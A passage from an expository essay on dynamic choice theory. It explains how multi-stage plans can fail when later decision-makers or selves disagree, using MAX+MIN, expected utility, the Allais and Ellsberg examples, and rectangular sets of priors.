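# Choosing a Multi-Stage Plan That Every Later Subagent Will Accept

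## Decision trees, plans and subagents

Many decisions come in stages. A firm decides whether to enter a market and later, if a competitor appears, whether to fight or sell. A multi-stage plan specifies in advance what to choose at each stage, including stages that will arise only if certain events happen. Decision theory studies such plans for one agent choosing under uncertainty, and game theory studies them for several agents whose choices affect one another. Philosophers and economists call the subject dynamic choice.

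Choosing a multi-stage plan is difficult mainly because nobody carries out the whole plan at once. Whoever reaches a later stage makes the decision there, and that may be another person, or the same person with a different view of what is best. A plan that looks best at the start can fail because someone drops it halfway. *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes a worker who always means to save for a decent retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes near, prefers one more small indulgence first.

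### The parts of a decision tree

A decision tree is a diagram of everything that can happen, in order. At a decision node, an agent picks one of several moves, while at a chance node, an event outside the agent's control determines what comes next. The first node is called the root. Every path from the root ends in a payoff, which here is a number, with larger numbers being better.

Consider a small tree with two decisions. At the root, the agent chooses Enter or Stay out, and then an event E either happens or doesn't. If the agent stayed out, it gets 4 if E happens and 19 if not. If it entered and E doesn't happen, it gets 20. If it entered and E happens, it chooses between Gamble and Settle. E has two cases, E1 and E2, and the agent learns which one holds only after this second decision. Settle gives 5 in both cases, while Gamble gives 0 in E1 and 12 in E2. The agent has no idea how likely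 any of these events are.

*Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities* (Jaffray, 1999) uses a tree of the same shape for a similar purpose. The payoffs here are invented for illustration.

A plan names a move for every decision point. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define it so that it covers even the points that the plan itself makes unreachable. By that definition the tree has four plans, because "Stay out, and Gamble if the choice should ever arise" differs from "Stay out, and Settle if it should". Those two pay the same whatever happens, so it does no harm to count them as one. (Where an agent cannot tell two nodes apart, the definition also requires the plan to name the same move at both. In the Enter tree the agent always knows where it is.)

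Once the plan and the true state of affairs are fixed, so is the path through the tree, and with it the payoff. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, uses this to turn every plan into a list of payoffs, one for each way the world might be:

| Plan | E1 | E2 | not-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter-Gamble | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Enter-Settle | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Stay out | 4 | 4 | 19 |

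Enter-Settle yields 1 more than Stay out in every column. Stay out is therefore a dominated plan, meaning that another feasible plan does better whatever happens. Neither Enter-Gamble nor Enter-Settle dominates the other, since each does better in one column.

A continuation is what remains of a plan from some decision point onward. It is also a list of payoffs, but a shorter one. At the second decision, Gamble is the list 0, 12 and Settle is the list 5, 5. Neither list includes the payoff of 20, because E has happened by then and 20 is no longer possible.

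### Control over the next move only

At the root, the agent can choose to enter but cannot yet choose to settle, because that choice comes later, if at all. Jaffray applies this to any decision node, where the decision-maker controls only the next decision and later decisions belong to later nodes. An agent that chooses Enter-Settle is therefore entering and expecting, or hoping, that Settle will follow. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had similarly observed that when a person spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, the path they judge best today is only the path they will start to follow.

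Binding oneself in advance is a move at the root of the tree that removes branches further down. Someone who can make that move has a different tree, but the agent at each node still controls one move. Strotz called this tactic precommitment and took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus orders his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz thought people could use precommitment only occasionally, because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and want to keep some options open.

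Without precommitment, later decision-makers may not follow a plan even if the tree allows it. Jaffray therefore distinguishes feasible continuations from available ones. A continuation is feasible if the tree contains the moves it requires, and available if the later decision-makers would make those moves. In the tree above, Enter-Settle is feasible, but it is available only if the decision-maker at the second decision would choose Settle.

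### One subagent for each decision point

In an ordinary game tree, as in Farina's (2024) lecture notes, *Foundations of extensive-form games*, every node except the final ones belongs to exactly one player, but a player may own many nodes. One way to model the problem is to split each player into separate decision-makers, called subagents, with one at each decision point. Each subagent makes one move and treats the moves of all the others as part of its circumstances.

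Strotz reached this picture by starting with a single person, whom he described as "an infinity of individuals" over time. He compared the person to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The oldest brother always decides how to divide the year's proceeds. Each brother cares about all the brothers, but to different degrees, and they all know that one will die each year, starting with the oldest. The brother in charge can try to tie up the estate in an irrevocable trust, or he can spend heavily on his favourites while he still has the power.

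In game theory, Selten (1975) also split players up, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, because he wanted to exclude equilibria that prescribe unreasonable behaviour in parts of a game that play never reaches. The usual summary of a game, a table of complete plans and their payoffs, hides those parts, so he introduced what he called the agent normal form. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a construction of this kind for a single decision-maker, in which every decision point gets its own player and all of these players receive the decision-maker's payoff.

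Agents who share a payoff can still disagree about plans, and Karni and Safra (1988) built their model around that fact in *Ascending Bid Auctions with Behaviorally Consistent Bidders*. An auctioneer calls out rising prices, and at each price every bidder stays in or withdraws for good. Each bidder is represented by a separate agent at each price, so an auction with three bidders and ten prices has thirty players. A bidder's agents all use the same formula to evaluate risky prospects, but they can rank the bidder's strategies differently because the formula is not linear in the probabilities. The strategy that looks best at the start may therefore no longer look best once the bidder reaches a later price. Karni and Safra gave this as their reason for departing from Selten's version of dividing a player into agents.

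Their auction also includes both kinds of subagent. The agents of one bidder are selves of the same person and know one another's preferences, while the agents of different bidders are separate people who can only assign probabilities to one another's preferences.

A decision tree does not show whether its subagents are selves of one person or separate people. That depends on how they are related outside the tree. Jaffray takes a self to be the part of the present mind that looks after the interests of the future person at a later node. It cannot be that future person, who may never exist and is not there at the start, when the plan is under discussion. Selves in this sense can confer before the first move, and they cannot hide their intentions from one another. Separate people may be unable to confer beforehand, and they can hide their intentions.

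Piccione and Rubinstein report a 1957 interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the decision-maker is an organisation of many agents who have the same interests and act on different occasions. Each agent carries instructions, and together these instructions form the plan. The agents may communicate badly, but a government that wants its policy to survive the next election is in a worse position, because its successor may have different aims.

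The Enter tree can describe one investor who reconsiders when E happens, or an executive who decides on entry and a manager who takes over if E happens and judges the outcome by the same rule as the executive. The arithmetic is the same for both readings, but they differ in how much each subagent can know about what the other intends.

### Where the two subagents disagree

Both subagents in the Enter tree score a plan, or what is left of one, by adding its highest possible payoff to its lowest. Jaffray used this rule, which he called MAX+MIN, and noted that one can defend it under complete ignorance, when there are no grounds for assigning probabilities. It ranks plans in the same order as the midpoint between their best and worst payoffs. Payoffs between the two extremes don't affect the score, so in the list 0, 12, 20 the 12 makes no difference.

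At the root the scores are:

- Enter-Gamble: 20 + 0 = 20
- Enter-Settle: 20 + 5 = 25
- Stay out: 19 + 4 = 23

The root subagent prefers the plan Enter-Settle. If E happens, the later subagent prefers to gamble, because it scores Gamble at 12 + 0 = 12 and Settle at 5 + 5 = 10.

Tastes haven't changed between the two decisions, and the root subagent could foresee the second in every detail. The subagents disagree because an outcome of 20 is possible at the root but not after E. At the root, both ways of entering have a best outcome of 20, so the root subagent compares only their worst outcomes and prefers 5 to 0. After E, the best outcomes are 12 for Gamble and 5 for the alternative. That difference of 7 in favour of Gamble outweighs the difference of 5 in the worst outcomes.

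If that payoff is some other positive number x instead of 20, Enter-Settle scores x + 5 at the root, and Enter-Gamble scores the larger of x and 12. The root subagent then prefers to settle after entering if x is above 7 and to gamble if x is below 7. The later subagent prefers Gamble whatever x is. For it to agree with the root in every such tree, its choice would have to depend on x, a payoff that it can no longer get. Jaffray made this point with his own version of the example, and it is a drawback of one way to resolve the conflict.

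The disagreement that Strotz studied has a different source and can arise without uncertainty. His consumer discounts satisfactions according to how far off they are, and they get closer as time passes. Suppose the current year has a weight of 1 and each of the next two years has a weight of one half. In 1956 the consumer makes a plan that gives 1957 and 1958 equal weight. When 1957 arrives, it has a weight of 1 and 1958 has a weight of one half, so the consumer no longer prefers that plan.

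### Three senses of "accept"

"Accept" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they give different answers in the Enter tree when we ask for a plan that every later subagent will accept.

In the strictest sense, a subagent accepts a plan when the plan's continuation scores highest by the subagent's own criterion. This preference is hard to observe because a subagent makes only one move and others make the rest, so what happens after its node may not be what it would have liked. Jaffray therefore defines preference at a node by a hypothetical choice, namely what the decision-maker would pick if this were the only decision left and each option fixed an entire continuation. He concedes that the answer can depend on how one fills in the rest of the imagined tree, so the definition remains somewhat arbitrary. This causes no trouble in the Enter tree, because the second decision is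 the last one, and the subagent there prefers Gamble.

Acceptance can also mean that a subagent would in fact carry out its part of the plan. Strotz had this sense in mind when he advised a person who cannot precommit to look for the best plan among those that he "will actually follow", a method now usually called sophisticated choice. Even an entirely selfish subagent may not do what it likes best. The root subagent's favourite plan is Enter-Settle, but if it foresees that Gamble will follow entry, it stays out, because entering would then score 20 and staying out scores 23.

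The third sense is looser. Jaffray supposes that a decision-maker will give up something for a shared aim, such as avoiding dominated plans, but refuses to fall short of the best it could do by more than a stated amount, its tolerance. Settling leaves the later subagent 2 points worse off than gambling, so with a tolerance of 2 or more it can accept Enter-Settle, even though it still prefers Gamble. If it then settles, it makes what philosophers call a resolute choice. But it could declare a tolerance of 2 at the start and still gamble when the time comes.

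Authors often conflate the first two senses. *Agents can get stuck in self-distrusting equilibria*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats dynamic consistency as requiring that an agent's later selves both approve of her plan and carry it out. A later subagent that merely tolerates the plan but carries it out meets only the second condition.

Precommitment works by changing which option the later subagent favours. Suppose the root subagent could sign a contract fining the later subagent 2 points for gambling. Gamble would then yield −2 or 10 and score 8, below the 10 for Settle. Enter-Settle would therefore be acceptable in all three senses.

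### Naive choice

A naive chooser doesn't consider any of this. At each decision point, it makes the first move of the continuation that currently scores highest and assumes the rest will follow. Jaffray calls such a decision-maker myopic, after the title of Strotz's paper.

In the Enter tree, the naive chooser values Enter-Gamble at 20, Enter-Settle at 25 and staying out at 23, so it enters, planning to settle. If E doesn't happen, it collects 20 and never discovers the flaw in its reasoning. If E happens, it compares 12 for gambling with 10 for settling, and gambles. It has then carried out Enter-Gamble, the plan it initially ranked last, 3 points below staying out. This may still turn out well, since in E2 the gamble brings 12 and the other plans would have brought 5 or 4. In E1 the gamble brings nothing, and either of the other plans would have brought at least 4.

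Strotz's consumer repeatedly makes the best plan he can, follows it until his next review, and then switches to whatever plan is best for the stock he has left. The path he follows is made up of the first parts of many plans and may match none of them. If he reviews continuously, each plan is valid only for the instant in which he makes it. Strotz called a person who never notices that he keeps changing plans a "spendthrift", and he recognised the type in anyone who resolves to start saving next month or to give up smoking after the weekend. He thought the spendthrift's mistake was to plan as if today's wishes and tomorrow's did not conflict, though he saw nothing irrational in the conflict itself.

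## When later subagents will not object: known probabilities

A planner should first check whether the subagents' criterion allows any conflict. If it doesn't, the planner can choose the plan that scores highest at the root and expect every later subagent to agree. When everyone knows the probabilities, expected utility allows no conflict in any tree. Under this criterion, each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the subagent values it, and a plan's score is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

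### Why expected utility never reverses a plan

Suppose that in the Enter tree E has a probability of 0.4 and that, if E happens, E1 and E2 are equally likely. Treat the payoffs as utilities. After E, Gamble scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 12 = 6, and Settle scores 5. At the root the scores are:

- Enter-Gamble: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 6 = 14.4
- Enter-Settle: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14
- Stay out: 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 4 = 13

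Both subagents now prefer to gamble after entry. The term 0.6 × 20 is part of the expected payoff for both ways of entering, so it cancels when the root subagent compares them. The remaining difference is 0.4, the later subagent's difference of 1 multiplied by the probability of E. Any other payoff in place of 20 would also cancel, whereas under MAX+MIN the payoff of 20 could change the root subagent's choice between the two.

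The same thing happens with any event and any plan. Expected utility is a sum with one term for each possible state of the world, namely the state's probability times the utility the plan yields there. Put the terms for states in which E happens into one group. Each of those probabilities equals P(E), the probability of E, times the probability of the state given E. P(E) therefore comes out as a common factor:

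score of the plan = P(E) × (score of its continuation after E) + P(not-E) × (score of what it yields otherwise)

The score after E uses a subagent's probabilities after it learns of E and updates by Bayes' rule. Here, that means ruling out the states without E and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. Suppose the later subagent could find a continuation that scores d points more than the planned one. Putting that continuation into the original plan would have raised the root's score by P(E) × d, so the original plan wasn't the best one. The same argument applies to every later decision.

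In *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017) call this property the optimality principle, meaning that every part of an optimal plan is itself optimal. The property also makes the best plan easy to find, because the planner can settle the last decisions first and work back to the root.

The argument holds only if P(E) is above zero. If the root subagent considers E impossible, what the plan prescribes after E doesn't affect the plan's score, so a plan that is best at the root may prescribe terrible actions after E. The subagents must also have the same utilities and initial probabilities. An executive and a manager who value outcomes differently can each maximise expected utility and still disagree, and so can the earlier and later selves of Strotz's consumer, whose weights change over time.

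How the later subagent updates also matters. If it reacts to E by giving E1 a probability of 0.6, it scores Gamble at 4.8 and settles, against the root's preference. Steele and Stefánsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory reports a stronger result by Brian Skyrms, about expected-utility maximisers who foresee their own later choices but plan to learn in some way other than Bayes' rule. For any such agent, he could construct a series of decisions in which it chooses a plan certain to turn out worse than another plan in the same tree.

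### The independence theorem

Expected utility is sufficient for agreement, and under some widely accepted conditions it is also necessary. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, gives a theorem that goes back to the economist Peter Hammond, restated with the more usual formalism of Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Peter Wakker. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with their probabilities, and it assumes the following:

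- **Ordering and continuity.** The subagent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive. If it prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q and some other mixture is worse.
- **Reduction of compound lotteries.** If the prize in a lottery is a ticket for another lottery, the subagent multiplies the probabilities through and cares only about the final result.
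- **Separability.** A choice at a decision point depends only on what can still happen from there. Etchart-Vincent and Hammond call this consequentialism.

Given these assumptions, dynamic consistency holds in every tree exactly when independence holds. Dynamic consistency means that the plan judged best at the start is still judged best at every later point it reaches. Independence means that mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third doesn't change the preference between them. So if a subagent prefers P to Q, it must also prefer "P with probability α, otherwise R" to "Q with probability α, otherwise R", for any R and any α above zero.

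A small tree shows why. With probability α the agent reaches a choice between P and Q, and otherwise it gets R. By reduction, the root subagent compares the two mixtures just described. By separability, the later subagent compares P with Q as if nothing had come before. If independence holds, the two comparisons agree, and repeating this step at each decision extends the result to larger trees. Conversely, if independence fails for some P, Q, R and α, the two subagents will disagree in the tree built from them. A criterion that produces no disagreement in any tree must therefore satisfy independence.

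John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a preference ordering satisfying continuity and independence is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Under these assumptions, therefore, no other criterion guarantees a plan that later subagents will accept in every decision tree.

This is hard to test on real people because the plan someone judges best at the root exists only in their head. Etchart-Vincent compares two versions of the same tree. In one, the person makes each decision when they reach it. In the other, events happen in the same order, but the person has to fix every decision before any uncertainty resolves. The person is dynamically consistent if their choices match across the two versions.

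### A conflict in the Allais tree

Many people violate independence in examples based on those of the economist Maurice Allais. Gilbert and Spanjaard use a version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and draw it as a tree. With probability 0.75 the agent gets nothing. With probability 0.25 it chooses between 3,000 dollars for sure and a gamble that pays 4,000 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. At the root, a plan to take the sure money gives a 0.25 chance of 3,000, and a plan to gamble gives a 0.2 chance of 4,000. Most people prefer the sure 3,000 to the gamble when offered just those two options, but prefer a 0.2 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000.

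No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the comparison at the root is between 0.25 times the utility of 3,000 and 0.2 times the utility of 4,000, which is the later comparison with both sides multiplied by 0.25.

Weighted expected utility does allow both. It gives each outcome x a utility u(x) and also a positive weight w(x), and it scores a lottery by dividing the average u by the average w. Gilbert and Spanjaard rescale the money so that 4,000 becomes 1 and 3,000 becomes 0.75, and then set u(x) = x² and w(x) = 1 − √x + x². Their functions give these scores:

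| Lottery | Average u | Average w | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 0.5625 | 0.6965 | 0.808 |
| 0.8 chance of 4,000 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 0.25 chance of 3,000 | 0.1406 | 0.9241 | 0.152 |
| 0.2 chance of 4,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 |

The later subagent narrowly prefers the sure money, but the root subagent clearly prefers the gamble. The preference reverses because an outcome of 3,000 has a weight of about 0.7, while 0 and 4,000 each have a weight of 1. When the 3,000 is certain, its low weight makes no difference because there is no other possible outcome. When there is also a large chance of getting nothing, the 0.25 probability of 3,000 counts as only about 0.19. The 0.2 probability of 4,000 still counts as 0.2, because 4,000 and 0 have the same weight.

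A criterion that violates independence doesn't make subagents disagree in every tree. Suppose the 0.75 branch paid 3,000 instead of nothing. At the root, the plan to take the sure money would then score 0.808 and the plan to gamble 0.805, so the two subagents would agree. A planner who finds that a criterion fails the general check therefore still has to check whether the subagents disagree in the particular tree.

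### Ways to escape the theorem

Someone who wants to keep Allais's preferences has to give up one of the other conditions or accept the conflict. Etchart-Vincent sets out three possibilities.

Dropping reduction removes the conflict by changing the root's preferences. With the functions above, the later subagent would be indifferent between the gamble and about 2,972 dollars. A root subagent could replace the gamble with this sum and compare a 0.25 chance of 3,000 with a 0.25 chance of 2,972. It would then agree that the sure 3,000 is better than the gamble. But it would still prefer a 0.2 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000 if each were offered as a single draw, even though the probabilities are identical. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often violate reduction in experiments, and that giving it up makes calculation in trees awkward, which may explain why few authors have pursued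 the idea.

Dropping separability changes the later subagent instead. When it reaches its decision, it takes into account that it had a 0.75 chance of getting nothing, and it gambles, as the root wanted. The economist Mark Machina argued that people with such preferences would do this naturally. Jaffray concluded that workable planning methods remain even without separability, so advice to decision-makers need not be limited to expected utility.

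The last possibility is to keep both conditions and accept that later subagents may not follow the plan that is best at the root. The planner then has to predict which plans they will abandon.

### Hammond's case for expected utility

The theorem itself doesn't favour any of these responses. Hammond has argued since the 1970s that a rational agent has no such freedom. His main premise is that we should be able to explain behaviour in any finite tree purely as a choice among the consequences available in it. The part of a tree that remains after an event is also a tree, so the premise applies to it too, and the agent must behave as if it were starting afresh.

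Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, rebuilt the argument around regret. By regret he means mistakes the agent could have foreseen, not disappointment at bad luck or any other feeling. He takes his example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, which seems small next to the car's price. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio.

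Hammond starts from an agent's preferences between pairs of lotteries, with a separate set for each event the agent might have learned. He calls these preferences prerational if some rule of behaviour, covering every finite tree, always leads to the results the agent would choose, according to those preferences, from everything the tree makes feasible. He proves that preferences are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities. Expected utility also requires continuity, which prerationality doesn't imply.

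The tree with P, Q and R shows how independence follows. At the later decision, only the choice between P and Q remains, so the agent picks whichever it prefers. If it picks P, the whole tree yields the mixture of P and R. Prerationality then requires the agent to prefer this mixture to the mixture of Q and R in a direct comparison, as independence demands. The weighted-utility agent violates this requirement in the Allais tree, where it ends up with a 0.25 chance of 3,000 although it would take the 0.2 chance of 4,000 in a direct choice between the two final lotteries.

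Hammond accepts that agents often revise their plans, but considers this irrelevant to the proof, since what an agent does at a node depends only on how it chooses when it gets there. He calls actual behaviour "dynamically consistent by construction". This makes the argument tidier, but also makes it depend almost entirely on the premise that an agent must treat the remainder of a tree as a fresh tree.

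Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen reject that premise. McClennen's agent settles on the gamble at the root and carries it out, so the result of the tree matches its direct choice between the final lotteries. It escapes Hammond's conclusion because what it does after the 0.25 event is not what it would do if someone just offered it the 3,000 or the gamble. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can count on choosing against its own later preferences for the sake of an old plan. If it cares about keeping commitments, they argue, that concern should already show up in its preferences at the time. They suspect that defenders of such choices have a different kind of tree in mind, one in which the later "decision" isn't a free choice. If they are right, Hammond's premise looks much more reasonable, but it then depends on a view about what later agents can do, which the theorem doesn't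 establish.

Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, also criticised Hammond's argument and proposed a replacement that she thought served his aims better. Her argument resembles a Dutch book (a set of bets that someone accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss), with the choices spread over time.

The Allais tree gives an example of such a loss. Before the first draw, someone offers the weighted-utility agent a contract that forces it to gamble if it gets the chance and takes 100 dollars out of any winnings. The agent foresees that without the contract it would take the sure 3,000, and at the root it scores that prospect at 0.152. It scores the contract's 0.2 chance of 3,900 at 0.192, so it signs. But gambling without the contract would have paid 4,000 instead of 3,900 on a win and the same otherwise, so the agent has knowingly chosen a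 dominated plan. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay for such a contract, because its later self would already do what its present self wants.

How damaging this is depends on how seriously one takes sure losses. Etchart-Vincent thinks critics exaggerate the danger of exploitation, since people can walk away when they notice they are losing money, and competition among exploiters would drive the amounts they extract towards zero. That reply is more convincing against repeated swindles than against the contract, which the agent buys once, with full understanding, to solve a real problem. McClennen's reply is stronger, because an agent that can be relied on to gamble has no reason to sign the contract.

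For readers unmoved by sure losses, Steele turned to an argument by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. He held that trees pose a problem for theories that give up only independence, and that theories that give up a complete, transitive ordering can avoid it. For Steele, the main issue was how to model a future choice between branches that the later agent finds equally good. Under expected utility, options that tie at a later decision also tie at the root, but for the weighted-utility agent they may not. If the sure amount in the Allais tree were about 2,972 dollars, the later subagent would be indifferent between its options, but the root subagent would still much prefer the gamble, so it would need to know how the later subagent breaks ties. Steele found this argument much more persuasive than earlier commentators had, though she also considered how one might resist it.

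Intransitive preferences bring their own problems, but not always the ones authors describe. Gilbert and Spanjaard imagine an agent that prefers die A to die B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A and is offered swaps to C, then to B, then back to A, for a small fee each time. An agent that reasons backwards from the end would pay one fee and stop at C, because it would see that swapping C for B leads to A, which it likes less than C. Gilbert and Spanjaard conclude instead that such an agent will accept every offer and end up with A again, three fees poorer, which is true of an agent that considers only the current swap.

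### Choosing how one will choose

A recent argument tries to reach a similar conclusion without relying on a sequence of choices by one agent. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) imagine a client who must leave instructions for a stockbroker without knowing which decision the broker will face. With probability 0.11, the broker will have to choose between a safe share worth £1 million and a risky one worth nothing if the company fails and £5 million otherwise. If this choice arises, the chance of failure is 1 in 11. With probability 0.89, there will be nothing to decide, and the client will get £1 million.

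An instruction to buy the safe share then guarantees £1 million. An instruction to buy the risky one gives a 0.10 chance of £5 million, a 0.89 chance of £1 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. These are the lotteries in the first of Allais's original examples, where many people take the sure million. So a client with Allais's preferences who would buy the risky share in person will tell the broker to buy the safe one. If the client would buy the safe share in person, the conflict arises when the 0.89 branch pays nothing instead. The safe instruction then gives a 0.11 chance of £1 million and the risky one a 0.10 chance of £5 million, and people with Allais's preferences choose the risky one. In both cases, the client wants the broker to buy the share that the client would not buy in person. If the client is indifferent between the shares, adding £1 to every payoff of the risky one breaks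 the tie and creates the same conflict.

Pettigrew and colleagues call a decision theory self-undermining if someone who followed it would rule out following it in this way. They show that any violation of independence produces such a case. They also show that expected utility never does, even when the decision one will face carries information about the world, provided one updates by Bayes' rule. Passing this test doesn't prove a theory correct, because a theory that permitted every option would also pass.

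The broker occupies the later decision point in the tree with P, Q and R, so the mathematics is the same, but the client makes only one decision. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, saw this as an advantage. Some philosophers consider a person's successive selves to be separate agents and don't think that losses they incur jointly make any of them irrational, but that objection does not apply to a single choice of instructions. The argument still depends on separability, because the client's two answers conflict only if the right choice between the shares is the same whatever else might have happened, which McClennen's agent denies.

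Pettigrew and colleagues admit that the probabilities in their example are rather odd, since they picked them to produce the conflict. To see how often the problem would arise, they tested risk-weighted expected utility, the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory in which an agent can give extra weight to bad outcomes, or to good ones, according to its attitude to risk. They assumed two possible states of the world and a choice between two options with randomly distributed utilities, and they varied the probabilities, the distributions and the attitude to risk. In every case they report, the agent would rather have someone with a slightly different attitude to risk make the choice, but they have no general theorem for this wider class of cases. Buchak had earlier defended the rationality of such agents in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, responding to objections from Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs.

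Pettigrew and colleagues also discuss a fourth way out, beyond Etchart-Vincent's three. The agent could change how it updates, so that learning which decision it faces alters its probabilities even though the decision carries no information about the world. With the right adjustment, its later choices would match the instructions it wanted to give. They consider this a serious drawback, and it means giving up Bayes' rule. The agreement between expected-utility maximisers also depends on that rule.

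### When the tree itself changes

The guarantee for expected utility applies within a single tree, but planners rarely work with the whole tree. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, considers agents who cut off branches that are too complicated to analyse. They replace each missing part with a numerical estimate of what a full analysis would have found it to be worth, then work backwards as usual. Chess programs do something similar when they stop searching and evaluate a position.

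Suppose the root subagent in the Enter tree estimates the value of the second decision at v without analysing it. Entering then scores 12 + 0.4v and staying out scores 13, so the subagent enters if its estimate is above 2.5. It doesn't need to know that the correct value is 6. A rough estimate can therefore be good enough for the first move, but the subagent at the second decision still has to analyse that decision.

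New branches that nobody had estimated can also appear. In Hammond's retelling of the story of Odysseus, earlier sailors thought they were choosing between a short route past the Sirens' island and a long detour, and sensibly took the short one. They faced the choice between sailing on and staying to die only when they heard the singing. The sorceress Kirke told Odysseus about that choice in advance and added options the sailors had never considered, wax for his crew's ears and ropes for himself. A later subagent that discovers such branches may drop the original plan even though it has the same utilities as the root subagent and updates correctly on everything the first tree contained.

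## When later subagents will not object: unknown probabilities

Expected utility requires a definite probability for every event, and often nobody can supply one. Decision theorists call this ambiguity. Some criteria for choosing under ambiguity guarantee that later subagents will accept the plan chosen at the root, but they do so by giving up something that made ambiguity worth modelling.

### The worst-case rule

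One way to represent ambiguity is to replace the single probability distribution with the set of all distributions the subagent takes seriously. The subagent then scores each plan by its lowest expected utility across the set. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the rule as easier to work with, and arguably more intuitive, than another model Schmeidler published in 1989. If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to expected utility.

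The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Each distribution in the set therefore gives red a probability of 1/3, black a probability between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the rest. Suppose a winning ticket is worth 100 units of utility. A ticket on red wins with probability 1/3, but a ticket on black may have no chance of winning, so an agent following the worst-case rule chooses red.

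If both tickets also pay on yellow, the red-or-yellow ticket is guaranteed only a 1/3 chance of winning, because there may be no yellow balls. The black-or-yellow ticket has exactly a 2/3 chance, so the rule now selects that one. In both cases the rule selects the ticket with known odds, as many people do.

### The urn in two stages

Suppose someone draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is, the subagent gets 100. If not, the subagent bets on red or black, and a correct bet pays 100. These are the lowest chances of winning that the set allows:

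| | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| At the root | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After "not yellow" | 1/3 | 0 |

The first row repeats the comparison between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. In the second row, the later subagent updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. If black had a probability of b before the update, red now has a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + b), which is 1 if the urn has no black balls and 1/3 if it has 60. Red's probability is therefore at least 1/3, but black's may be 0, so the later subagent bets on red even though the root subagent planned to bet on black.

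Using any one of the distributions alone would give consistent advice, since that is just expected utility. The conflict arises because the worst case changes. At the root, a shortage of black balls does not hurt the plan of betting on black, because it means more yellow balls, which also pay. Once yellow is ruled out, the yellow balls no longer make up for the missing black ones. The 20 in the Enter tree had a similar effect on MAX+MIN.

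If yellow paid nothing, both subagents would bet on red. In *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2010) uses this pair of trees to connect the conflict with Savage's sure-thing principle. After "not yellow", the two trees look the same, so a subagent that considers only what can still happen must make the same bet in both. The root can agree with it in both only if the root's ranking of red and black does not depend on what yellow pays, but in Ellsberg's preferences it does. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) conclude that no model that works backwards from the last decision can reproduce both of Ellsberg's choices in these trees.

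Using a different updating rule may only move the conflict to the other tree. One well-known rule keeps just the distributions that gave the announcement the highest probability. Here the only one left has 60 black balls, so the later subagent gives black a chance of 2/3 and bets on it. That matches the root's plan when yellow pays 100, but when yellow pays nothing, the root wants red and the later subagent still bets on black. Hanany and Klibanoff report that every updating rule in the earlier literature produces a reversal in at least one of the two trees.

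If the conflict remains, the root subagent may have to settle for a lower-scoring plan. Siniscalchi adds a safe option at the root, which in this example would pay 50 on red or black and 100 on yellow, for a worst-case score of 50. The root subagent would rather enter and bet on black, which scores 66.7, but it foresees that a later subagent would bet on red, which scores 33.3, so it takes the safe option.

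### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, identified the sets of distributions that prevent such reversals, which are called rectangular. Any distribution over the urn combines the marginal probability of each announcement, here "yellow" or "not yellow", with the conditional probability of each colour given the announcement. A set is rectangular if multiplying the marginal from one distribution in the set by conditionals from others always gives a distribution that is already in the set. In a longer tree, the same must hold at each stage.

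On a rectangular set, the search for the worst case splits into separate searches. The root can find the worst conditionals after each announcement, which give exactly the later subagents' scores, and then find the worst marginal with which to average those scores. A continuation that a later subagent scores higher can therefore never lower the root's score. Epstein and Schneider proved that subagents who all use the worst-case rule are dynamically consistent exactly when their set is rectangular and they update each distribution by Bayes' rule. (They assume that tastes stay the same and that every distribution gives every event some probability.)

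The urn's set is not rectangular. The chance of "not yellow" runs from 1/3 to 1, and so does the chance of red given "not yellow". But the two are linked, because their product is the chance of red, which must be 1/3 since 30 of the 90 balls are red. Making the set rectangular breaks that link. The smallest rectangular set containing the original includes a distribution in which both chances are 1/3, so red has a probability of 1/9, and another in which both are 1, so red is certain.

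With the enlarged set, the root scores the two plans as follows:

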